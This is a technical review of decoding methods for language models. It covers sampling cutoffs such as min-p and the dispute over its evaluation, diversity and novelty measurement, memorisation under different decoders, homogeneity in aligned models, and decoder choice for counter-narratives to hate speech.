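| Typical | The fewest, in order of $\lvert -\log p(v) - H \rvert$, with $\sum p(v) \ge \tau$ | τ = 0.4 | B, C |
| Eta | $p(v) > \min(\varepsilon, \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, e^{-H})$ | ε = 0.0009 | All five |
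| Min-p | $p(v) \ge m \cdot \max_u p(u)$ | m = 0.3 | A, B, C, D |
| P-less | $p(v) \ge \sum_u p(u)^2$ | None | A |

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) introduced typical sampling, which applies the idea that speakers spread information evenly. It adds tokens in order of how close their surprisal is to the entropy, here 1.45. B has a surprisal of 1.39, C has 1.90 and A has 0.92, so B and C go in before A. Typical sampling is the only rule in the table that can discard the most probable token.

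Eta-sampling, from Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), starts with a minimum probability ε and lowers it when the model has many options. Suppose a story needs a name and 2,000 names are equally likely, at 0.0005 each. A fixed minimum of 0.0009 would discard them all, but eta-sampling lowers the minimum to 0.000015 and keeps them.

Min-p sampling, introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fraction m of the most probable token's. With m = 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12. D is exactly at the threshold and stays, E is removed, and rescaling gives 0.43, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.13. The recommended settings, between 0.05 and 0.1, would keep all five tokens. The same settings are strict when the model is confident. If the distribution starts 80%, 7%, 3%, top-p at 0.9 keeps all three tokens, while min-p at 0.1 has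 a threshold of 8% and keeps only the top one.

*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) removes the setting. Its threshold is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. For the five tokens it is 0.27, so only A survives and the result is the same as greedy decoding. The threshold never excludes the top token, because the sum of squares cannot exceed the largest probability. If n tokens are equally likely, the threshold is 1/n and all of them stay. The drawback is that a user who wants more variety can adjust only the temperature.

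### What temperature does to a cutoff

Temperature is usually applied before the cutoff, so a high temperature can make top-p keep many unlikely tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 and 50,000 tail tokens share the other 0.1 equally. At a temperature of 2, the right token's probability falls to about 0.013, and the tail takes the rest. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps about 45,000 tail tokens. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the right token, because each tail token is still about 670 times less likely.

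Min-p also loosens as temperature rises, but predictably. Temperature T raises every ratio of token probabilities to the power 1/T, so a min-p setting of m at temperature T keeps the same tokens as a setting of m^T at temperature 1. At temperature 3, a setting of 0.1 keeps every token whose probability at temperature 1 is at least 1/1,000 of the top token's.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this by having a model predict the next word in a sentence that says rainbows result from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, that falls to 34.4%, and a top-p sampler draws a word other than "light" or "sunlight" more than half the time, while min-p keeps only those two words.

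### The min-p dispute

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which selected it for a talk. Part of the evidence is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are their percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 84.9 with greedy decoding:

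| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| 1.0 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At ordinary temperatures, using a cutoff matters, but top-p and min-p work equally well. At temperatures of 1.5 and 2, min-p is far better than top-p but still much worse than greedy decoding. (For min-p at 0.1, the appendix gives identical scores for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models at temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3, which looks like a copying error.) On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral 7B at a temperature of 3 scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The result therefore shows that min-p kept the text coherent enough to contain an answer, but it is little evidence of reasoning.

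Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity on a scale of 1 to 10. After attention checks, 54 raters remained. They reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in every setting.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, checked the published data and found that the original min-p paper had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with no cutoff. Its statistical test also pooled all the conditions, including one that set top-p to 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and got a diversity score of about 2. They then ran 12 separate tests on the settings meant to give high diversity, comparing min-p with top-p and with no cutoff. Five were significant at the 5% level, and one remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

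Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, so these data don't show that it is useless. But every rater read the same three stories for each condition, so the ratings reflect those stories more than the sampler. Uncut sampling at a temperature of 1 appeared in two parts of the survey, scoring 7.55 for quality in one and 7.96 in the other. That difference is larger than nine of the 12 gaps in min-p's favour.

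Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a GSM8K experiment on nine small models, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. They tried 31 temperatures and six cutoff settings per sampler, and compared the best score each sampler reached after the same number of attempts. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post, also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. A rerun with a different prompt format gave similar results, except that min-p did best on two Gemma models. In the original paper's tests with an AI judge, min-p was tuned about twice as much as top-p and ten times as much as uncut sampling. Schaeffer (2026) writes in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that a labmate spent three months trying to improve on min-p and found that uneven tuning could make almost any sampler look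 best.

Nguyen and colleagues responded mainly by revising their paper. They added the missing scores and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They defend comparing samplers at the same temperature, arguing that users typically choose a temperature, and they point to other developers who replicated the high-temperature results. Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare samplers this way or to let each use its best temperature. When each uses its best temperature, the best scores mostly come from low temperatures, where all the samplers are alike. Min-p has an advantage only when the user has already chosen a high temperature.

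They also ran a new human study with full-length stories and instructions to penalise incoherence. They say the software in the original study hid the differences by applying temperature after the cutoff. That can't be the whole explanation, because uncut sampling has no cutoff, yet its quality score at a temperature of 3 fell from about 6.8 in the original study to 1.0 in the new one. The original software may have applied a top-k cutoff by default.

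In the new study, min-p at 0.1 scored 5.80 for quality at a temperature of 3, against 1.23 for top-p at 0.9. But min-p scored 7.57 at a temperature of 1, so raising the temperature made its stories worse. Greater diversity could justify that loss, but the evidence for it depends on one number. The paper reports a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at a temperature of 2, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the published data that this score should be 5.80, which is lower than every sampler's diversity score at a temperature of 1. The revised paper still reports 7.80 and concludes that min-p consistently outperforms existing methods.

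### What the newer cutoffs add

Later experiments by other groups partly support each side. Tan and colleagues had an AI judge compare stories that Llama-2-7B generated with each sampler to stories from uncut sampling at a temperature of 1. When the samplers also ran at a temperature of 1, top-p won 62% of the comparisons, min-p 57% and p-less 55%. With 100 prompts, these gaps could be due to chance. At a temperature of 2, top-p won none, min-p won 49% and p-less won 66%.

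The stability limits diversity, at least on their science questions. With min-p and p-less, the diversity of the answers was 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.64 at a temperature of 2, so the cutoff removed almost all of the variety that the higher temperature would have added. With top-p, diversity rose to 1.00, but the text was mostly useless as an answer. *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, counts min-p, like top-k and top-p, among the methods that are extremely sensitive to temperature, and proposes another cutoff to avoid this.

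At a temperature of 1, a current model may need no cutoff for ordinary conversation. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, tested the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. At that temperature, the model won 23.6% of comparisons with top-p at 0.95 and 23.4% with no cutoff. At a temperature of 1.5 with no cutoff, it won 8.6%.

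On maths problems, Troshin and colleagues found that existing samplers mostly lose about the same accuracy for a given gain in diversity, with "no clear winner" among them. They attribute this to a limit shared by every rule based on the model's probabilities. A flat distribution can mean that many continuations are good, or that only one is right and the model can't identify it. Their method trains a small classifier on the model's internal state to recognise steps where sampling is risky. It uses greedy decoding at those steps and min-p elsewhere. At the same accuracy, it gave more diversity than min-p alone, though the gap was small at temperatures of 0.5 and below.

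## How much novelty and diversity does sampling add?

People use sampling mainly for variety, and they accept some odd tokens and wrong answers to get it. It is hard to measure how much variety sampling adds, because unwanted text also raises the usual scores.

### What diversity scores count

Two common diversity scores count paraphrases and nonsense as variety. One is the ratio of distinct words to all words. If a model writes the metaphors "time is a river", "time is a stream" and "time is a thief", the ratio is 0.5. "Stream" raises it as much as "thief" does, although a stream is the same idea as a river. Twelve words picked at random from a dictionary would probably score 1. The ratio also falls as texts get longer, because common words such as "the" recur. The other score, Self-BLEU, measures how much each output overlaps in wording with the model's other outputs.

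Researchers can exclude nonsense when they can check the answers. On maths problems, Troshin and colleagues generated 25 answers per problem and counted distinct word sequences only in the correct ones. They also computed the answers' perplexity under a second model, since very improbable text is often noise.

Researchers often use embeddings to compare the meaning of texts rather than their wording. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists is close to 1 when the texts mean similar things. It is hard to know what counts as a high score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as the river and the thief, score 0.70 to 0.72. An average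 of 0.75 therefore doesn't show that a model keeps repeating one idea.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count ideas more directly. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,000 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on them. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 further pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix. This is accurate enough for comparing models, but not for trusting any single judgement.

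### The quality–diversity curve

A single pair of scores, one for quality and one for diversity, can also mislead, because changing the temperature trades one for the other. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this had confused research on generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text, in which one network writes and a second tries to tell its text from real text. Many groups were training these models at the time, and they reported better quality than ordinary language models.

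One standard test used artificial data from a fixed network, the "oracle", which could compute exactly how probable any generated text was. Lower scores were better. Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, so it beat every GAN at the two lower temperatures. But at 0.001 the model wrote the same text over and over, and the test could not detect this repetition.

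Caccia and colleagues proposed comparing models with a temperature sweep, which involves generating text from each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. A model whose curve is better everywhere is the better model, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the user wants. In their sweeps, the ordinary models beat the GANs along the whole curve.

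Their samples from a model trained on news show how the text changes along such a curve. At a temperature of 0, the model wrote the same sentence about a company's shares each time. At 0.7, the sentences were fluent and varied. At 1.0, they were grammatical but often didn't make sense, and at 2.0 the grammar broke down too, as in "forget there are now unique developments organized personally". Part of the dispute over min-p was about the same issue.

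### Copying from the training text

Diversity scores compare outputs with one another, so they can't show whether a model wrote something new. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) introduced RAVEN, a set of tests that check which runs of words and which grammatical structures in a text had already appeared in the training data. They ran the tests on text from four models, including GPT-2, and, as a baseline, on human text that the models had not seen, because people also reuse phrases.

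The models' text was much less novel than human text in small units, such as pairs of grammatically linked words, but as novel or more so in larger units, such as the structure of a whole sentence. Even so, the models sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. Raising the temperature, k or p made the text more novel, but every change that did so also made it worse, so novelty trades off against quality, as diversity does. Novel text from GPT-2 was usually grammatical, though it fairly often contradicted itself or made no sense.

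### Memorised passages under greedy decoding and sampling

Long copied passages raise copyright and privacy concerns, and recent work examines which decoder produces them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) distinguishes *memorisation* from *extraction*. A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means prompting the model until the passage appears in the output.

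The older test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding continues it word for word. Greedy decoding always produces the same output for a given prompt, so the result is either yes or no. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a newer test, which computes the probability that a given sampler would produce the exact continuation. The passage counts as extracted if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

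Two invented passages of 50 tokens show how the tests can disagree:

- In the first, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at every step. Greedy decoding copies the passage every time. Pure sampling copies it with a probability of 0.9^50, or about once in 194 runs.
- In the second, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at 49 steps. At the remaining step it gives the right token 0.45 and a different one 0.50. Greedy decoding never copies the passage. Pure sampling copies it in more than a quarter of runs.

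Greedy decoding therefore errs in both directions. It misses passages that sampling would often reproduce, and it makes others look certain to appear even though sampling would rarely produce them. Sampling only a few times can also miss passages, since ten runs would have only about a 5% chance of reproducing the first passage even once. Sampling settings also matter. Top-p at 0.9 would keep only the right token at every step of the first passage, so it would copy the passage in every run, as greedy decoding does.

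*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that the probabilistic test should miss fewer memorised passages than greedy decoding. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), repeating a prompt hundreds or thousands of times produced exact copies of copyrighted text in some runs. For many works, one exact 50-token copy might come with hundreds of outputs that were not exact copies.

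But many of those other outputs were nearly exact copies. Sampling changed a few words in a memorised passage, so the test no longer counted it as a copy. Some of the novelty that sampling seems to add is of this kind. Any one sampled text may be less likely to contain a copy than the greedy text, but a service that answers the same kind of prompt thousands of times will eventually produce copies that greedy decoding would never have produced.

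### Aligned models repeat themselves even when sampled

Most people use aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The base model is the model before that training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1 with four aligned versions, at two sizes. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, though not as evenly as true random numbers. The aligned models strongly preferred 7, and Meta's own aligned version chose it most of the time.

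They also had the models play hide and seek against a program that could see the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. A player who hid at random would win about 86% of rounds. The larger base model won 75.5%, and Meta's aligned version of it won 31%. In four contests between short poems on everyday topics, human judges always picked a base-model poem as the most original but never as the most pleasant. Judges' overall preferences, the kind developers use to train aligned models, followed pleasantness more closely than originality.

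NoveltyBench tests this with 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. Of these prompts, 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues sampled each of 20 models ten times per prompt at a temperature of 1 and counted the distinct answers. They also computed a "utility" score out of 10, which gives no credit for repeated answers and less weight to later ones, because a user may stop asking. By their formula, a model that repeats one answer of quality 8 ten times scores about 1.8, while one that gives ten different answers of quality 8 scores 8.

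| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models gave more distinct answers, but Llama-3.2-1B shows why that isn't enough. It had the most distinct answers and a lower utility than GPT-4o, because many of its answers were poor. The larger models had the opposite problem. Five samples from GPT-4o all named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car to get in 2023, while eight human respondents named eight different cars. (A consistent recommendation may be what a buyer wants, as Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge. Rolling an imaginary 20-sided die is a clearer case, and there GPT-4o's five rolls all fell between 13 and 17.)

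Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 models 50 times on each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They warn that repeated exposure to similar text could make human thought more uniform.

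Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute how much these numbers show. They repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models, and the average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the original. But 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed *different* ideas also exceeded 0.8. By their estimate, the original answers exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as that, so a real effect remains, though a smaller one than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. (The 61.2% they use for the original answers may not be a share of pairs at all. Jiang and colleagues describe it that way, but their method averages the pairs for each request first, so the ratio is rough.)

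The metaphors also did not fall into two groups. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and a weaver in 13.6%, which was less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer images. This corrects the description more than the conclusion, since four in five answers still used the same image. A larger gap is that neither study established how often people would compare time to a river, which is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

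### Does a higher temperature bring the variety back?

Training may narrow a model's answers in much the same way as a low temperature does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the people who rate answers for training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the one that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore model a rating as the true quality r of the answer plus a bonus, α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training then balances the rating against a penalty β for moving away from the base model, and the best result is

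$$P_{\text{aligned}}(y) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters, and raising a probability to a power above one sharpens the distribution. Suppose the base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 2% and 1%. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, γ is 4, so the first joke goes from twice as likely as the second to 16 times as likely.

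A temperature of γ would not fully undo this. Raising the whole expression to the power 1/γ would restore the base model's probabilities, but it would also shrink the quality term, making bad answers more likely too. Decoders also apply temperature to one token at a time, which, as Caccia and colleagues point out, differs from applying it to the probability of a whole text.

Temperature acts on one token at a time, and it tends to change the wording of an answer more easily than the idea. Suppose that after "Time is a" a model gives "river" a probability of 0.97 and "thief" 0.03, and that the rest of the answer involves 20 choices between two equally likely words. At a temperature of 1, two answers about rivers will match word for word only about once in a million times. At a temperature of 2, "river" still has a probability of 0.85. The 20 word choices were already as varied as they could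 be at a temperature of 1, and most answers are still about rivers after the temperature doubles.

Experiments mostly agree that changing the sampling settings leaves much of the sameness in place. When Jiang and colleagues switched to min-p and a temperature of 2, the share of cases with similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61.2%, so most answers were still much alike. West and Potts report that the bias in models' random numbers persisted after they used temperature to adjust for the models' different entropies. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that similar stories kept appearing at high temperatures, and they blame part of the problem on the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's in a chat. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same narrowing in post-trained models and attributes part of it to training data and learned weights, which a decoder can't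 change.

Where a higher temperature does add new ideas, it also adds errors. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested this in 14 models. They took candidate next tokens at a given point in a text, had the model finish the text from each one with greedy decoding, and asked an AI judge whether the result was valid. Many valid tokens ranked far down the list among invalid ones, so any cutoff either dropped valid tokens or let in invalid ones. Larger models ranked them only slightly better.

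They then tuned the temperature and cutoff of each sampler to give the most diversity while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid. On a score that rises as outputs differ more in meaning, top-p and sampling with no cutoff both averaged 0.25, min-p 0.29 and top-k 0.33. An "oracle" that drew the first two tokens only from those judged valid, then sampled normally, averaged 0.40. The scores varied considerably, with a spread of 0.11 to 0.15 around each average, but the oracle's result suggests that the models have good alternatives that ordinary samplers rarely reach.

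In one simple task, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to name a random US state. It gave very uneven probabilities but ranked every valid token above every invalid one. A cutoff that kept exactly the valid tokens, combined with a suitable temperature, produced all the states about equally often and nothing else. This method did not work as well for random digits. It also requires knowing how many tokens are valid, which is unknown for the next word of a story.

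### Asking for several answers at once

An easier way to get variety is to change the prompt. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The user can also ask for answers with a probability below 0.10, to push the model towards unusual ones. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match the ones in its next-token distribution. Still, when Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, the stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

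On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, measured by embeddings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured the diversity of Tulu-70B's poems at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after further training on preferences between answers. Verbalized Sampling kept the final model at about 30%. Across temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, it still produced more varied poems than direct requests at a given quality.

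Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

| Task | Direct request | List of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions with many right answers. Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With GPT-4o and 100 answers, the plain request found 92.8% of the possible answers and a version that asked for probabilities found 87.2%.

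Lists have an advantage over independent samples because the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. NoveltyBench supports this. Telling the model to be original barely helped, but keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one brought three leading models up to roughly the diversity of the eight human respondents. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also tried five more imaginative wordings of the metaphor request. All five raised embedding diversity, and the most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 at best, which could be chance.

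A list can be varied without being random. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in a single answer, the models' numbers became much more evenly distributed. But the aligned models avoided repeats. Their lists most often had none, while truly random lists most often had three. Avoiding repeats suits someone who wants ten story ideas, but it would bias a simulation that needs ten rolls of a die.

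## Which decoder writes better replies to hate speech?

Sampling adds variety but also more errors, and writers of counter-narratives can't easily accept either vagueness or errors. A reply that would fit any hateful post gives nobody a reason to think again, and a rude or false one can make the exchange worse. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021) show this in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* with answers to a post claiming that Muslims only kill and rape. One answer denies the claim and asks for evidence, which is acceptable but would fit almost any post. Another explains that most child abusers already know their victims, and mentions a Muslim woman who ran to help the victims of a stabbing in Manchester. A third insults the author of the post, which breaks the guidelines that charities give their staff.

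Specific replies can also be false. In the same paper, a GPT-2 model trained on counter-narratives answered a post about Muslims "invading" the country by stating that 16,938,000 Muslims lived in the UK in 2016. The true figure was a little over 3 million, so the reply gave the post's author a number more than five times too high.

### Beam search against three samplers

Tekiroğlu and colleagues ran the main comparison of decoders on this task. They used 5,003 pairs of hateful posts and replies, which GPT-2 had helped to draft and three experts had reviewed. On 4,003 of these pairs, they trained GPT-2, DialoGPT (an extension of GPT-2 for conversation), BART and T5 (which encode the whole post before generating a reply), and BERT (which was built to analyze text and which they adapted to generate it). They ran each model with four decoders: beam search with a width of 5 and a penalty on repeated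 tokens, top-k with k = 40, top-p with p = 0.92, and top-k and top-p together.

Each combination of model and decoder generated five replies to each of 500 test posts, so each post had 100 replies. For each post and model, Tekiroğlu and colleagues kept the reply, out of 20, whose wording overlapped most with the reply in the dataset. Two expert annotators then rated the five remaining replies to each of 200 posts, 1,000 replies in all. They scored suitability, specificity and grammar from 1 to 5, and marked which replies they would choose to edit and use.

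| | Beam search | Top-k | Top-p | Top-k and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition rate | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| Novelty | 0.561 | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| Suitability | 3.94 | 3.16 | 3.15 | 3.32 |
| Specificity | 2.50 | 2.72 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| Grammar | 4.93 | 4.66 | 4.68 | 4.69 |
| Annotators would use it | 83% | 72% | 72% | 76% |
| Toxicity | 0.398 | 0.374 | 0.381 | 0.352 |
| Replies rated | 187 | 271 | 249 | 293 |

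Beam search repeated itself about twice as much as the samplers and stayed closer to the training replies. Its replies were also the most suitable, by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The samplers' replies were more specific, but the gap was only about a quarter of that size, and every decoder scored below the midpoint of the scale for specificity.

The example replies include both generic and unsafe text. BERT with beam search answered a post blaming migrants for the migrant crisis by saying that migrants "are our brothers and sisters", a phrase the annotators saw repeatedly, whatever group the post attacked. BART with top-k sampling answered a post calling Islam violent by first defending Muslims, but then accepted the claim it was supposed to counter, asking, "How can you say this about a religion that promotes terror and war?"

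The effect of the decoder varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-2, switching from beam search to top-k lowered suitability from 4.31 to 3.04 and raised specificity from 2.50 to 3.15. With BART, top-k was slightly more suitable than beam search (3.97 against 3.76) and about as specific, so there was no trade-off.

Tekiroğlu and colleagues recommend GPT-2 with top-k because they value novelty and specificity and want a tool that offers drafts to charity workers. Several different drafts are more useful to these workers than one reliable draft. If each sampled reply had an independent 72% chance of being usable, a worker who saw three would have at least one usable reply 98% of the time. Real replies aren't independent, since some posts are hard for every draft, but being able to choose among drafts still offsets some of beam search's lead. Beam search would make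 more sense for someone who needed a single reply to each post.

### What "safer" can mean here

Beam search had the highest toxicity score of the four decoders. Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2022) recommend it for "safer" replies, but the evidence supports only the claim that the replies are more suitable and more generic. *Weigh Your Own Words* (Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023) cites their paper as saying that beam-search replies are safer, without the quotation marks.

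The same data are weak evidence that beam search is *more* toxic. It had the highest toxicity score of the four decoders with BART, T5 and DialoGPT, the second highest with GPT-2 and the lowest with BERT. Much of the overall gap comes from 37 BART replies that averaged 0.487.

The scores may also reflect which groups a reply names, not only how rude it is. They come from Perspective, a Google classifier, and classifiers for abusive language can learn to give higher scores to text that names groups people often attack. Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues build on research that found this fault in hate-speech detectors. If Perspective shares it, "The vast majority of Muslims are peaceful people" would score higher because it contains the word "Muslims", and a decoder that often returned such sentences would look more toxic without being ruder. Tekiroğlu and colleagues did not test for this. One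 could replace the group's name with a neutral word, such as "teachers", and score the reply again.

An average of 0.35 to 0.40 does seem high for replies of this kind. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, used Perspective to score replies that an instruction-trained Llama-2 model wrote to 128 toxic Reddit comments, and none scored above 0.43. Most of those comments were obscene or insulting rather than attacks on a group, so there was less need for the replies to name one. The contrast fits the suspicion about group names but doesn't establish it.

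### Unfamiliar targets and automatic editing

The targets of hate speech change, so Tekiroğlu and colleagues also tested how well a model replies to hate speech against a group missing from its training data. Using 600 pairs for each of five targets (Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims and women), they trained five versions of GPT-2, leaving out a different target each time. With top-k sampling, the replies overlapped much less with the reference replies than in the first experiment and were more novel.

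Overlap was highest for Muslims and women. Tekiroğlu and colleagues attribute this to related groups that remained in the training data, because replies defending Jews resembled those defending Muslims, and replies defending LGBT+ people resembled those defending women. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on correlations across five targets.

When they repeated the test with beam search, the replies had a novelty of 0.67 to 0.74, against 0.75 to 0.77 for top-k, which they interpreted as weaker generalisation. But nobody rated the replies in this experiment, and when a model says something new about an unfamiliar group, it may be wrong. More encouragingly, GPT-2's sampled replies repeated one another about as much as the reference replies did, with repetition rates of 4.6 to 5.3 against 4.4 to 5.2.

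Tekiroğlu and colleagues also tried to fix mistakes after decoding. They trained a second GPT-2 as an editor on 4,185 examples from the dataset, which includes both GPT-2's drafts and the versions that experts corrected. Two annotators then compared replies before and after automatic editing, using the 50 that the editor had changed most in each of two sets. For the drafts in the dataset, they preferred the edited reply in 26% of cases and the original in 14%. For new replies from GPT-2 with top-k, the figures were 37% and 19%. The rest were ties. Both gaps favour the edited replies, but with so few replies, either could be chance. Such an editor could in principle let a system sample freely and repair the result, but this one corrected only some of the replies.

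### Problems with the comparison

Each of the 1,000 rated replies was chosen from 20 candidates as the closest to a reference reply, so they aren't typical outputs of their decoders. A charity answering a new post has no reference reply and couldn't make this selection. The selection probably removed many of the worst sampled replies. If so, ordinary samples would be less suitable than the table suggests, and beam search's real lead would be larger.

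That argument assumes that overlap with the reference tracks quality, but automatic measures often don't. Cima and colleagues ranked seven ways of producing replies by automatic indicators and by human ratings. On a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), the agreement between the rankings was −0.05 with one group of raters and −0.43 with another. Their indicators did not include overlap with a reference reply, so the result is a reason for caution but does not test the assumption directly.

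The contest also left unequal numbers of replies from each decoder. Beam search supplied only 187 of the 1,000, and half of those came from GPT-2 and DialoGPT, compared with about a third of the top-k replies. Weighting the five models equally when averaging each decoder's scores removes this imbalance between models and hardly changes the result. Beam search scores 3.86 for suitability, compared with 3.13 to 3.34 for the samplers, and 2.49 for specificity, compared with 2.66 to 2.73. Reweighting cannot correct for differences between the posts that each decoder's replies answer. A beam-search reply was selected only if it was the closest to the reference, which is most likely on posts where the reference was itself a stock answer.

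GPT-2 helped draft the dataset, which could have favoured it in the overlap scores. Tekiroğlu and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that DialoGPT, trained on different data, also did well. That only partly answers the concern, because DialoGPT is an extension of GPT-2. The possible bias affects the ranking of models more than the ranking of decoders.

A later experiment with the same dataset avoided the contest. Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues had GPT-2 write one reply per post, and seven annotators rated a sample. They compared beam search with contrastive search, which considers the few most probable tokens at each step and picks one that is likely but not too similar to the text so far. Like beam search, it is deterministic. (Top-k and top-p sampling had done worse than these two on automatic scores in a preliminary test.)

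| GPT-2 replies | Repetition rate | Suitability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar targets, beam search | 16.6 | 3.68 | 2.60 |
| Familiar targets, contrastive search | 11.8 | 3.46 | 2.62 |
| Unfamiliar targets, beam search | 20.0 | 3.52 | 2.10 |
| Unfamiliar targets, contrastive search | 13.5 | 3.45 | 2.18 |

Contrastive search reduced repetition by about 30% without any randomness, but its replies were still far more repetitive than the reference replies, which had a repetition rate of 3.9. They were also hardly more specific than those from beam search. A decoder can therefore produce more varied wording across a collection of replies without answering individual posts more precisely.

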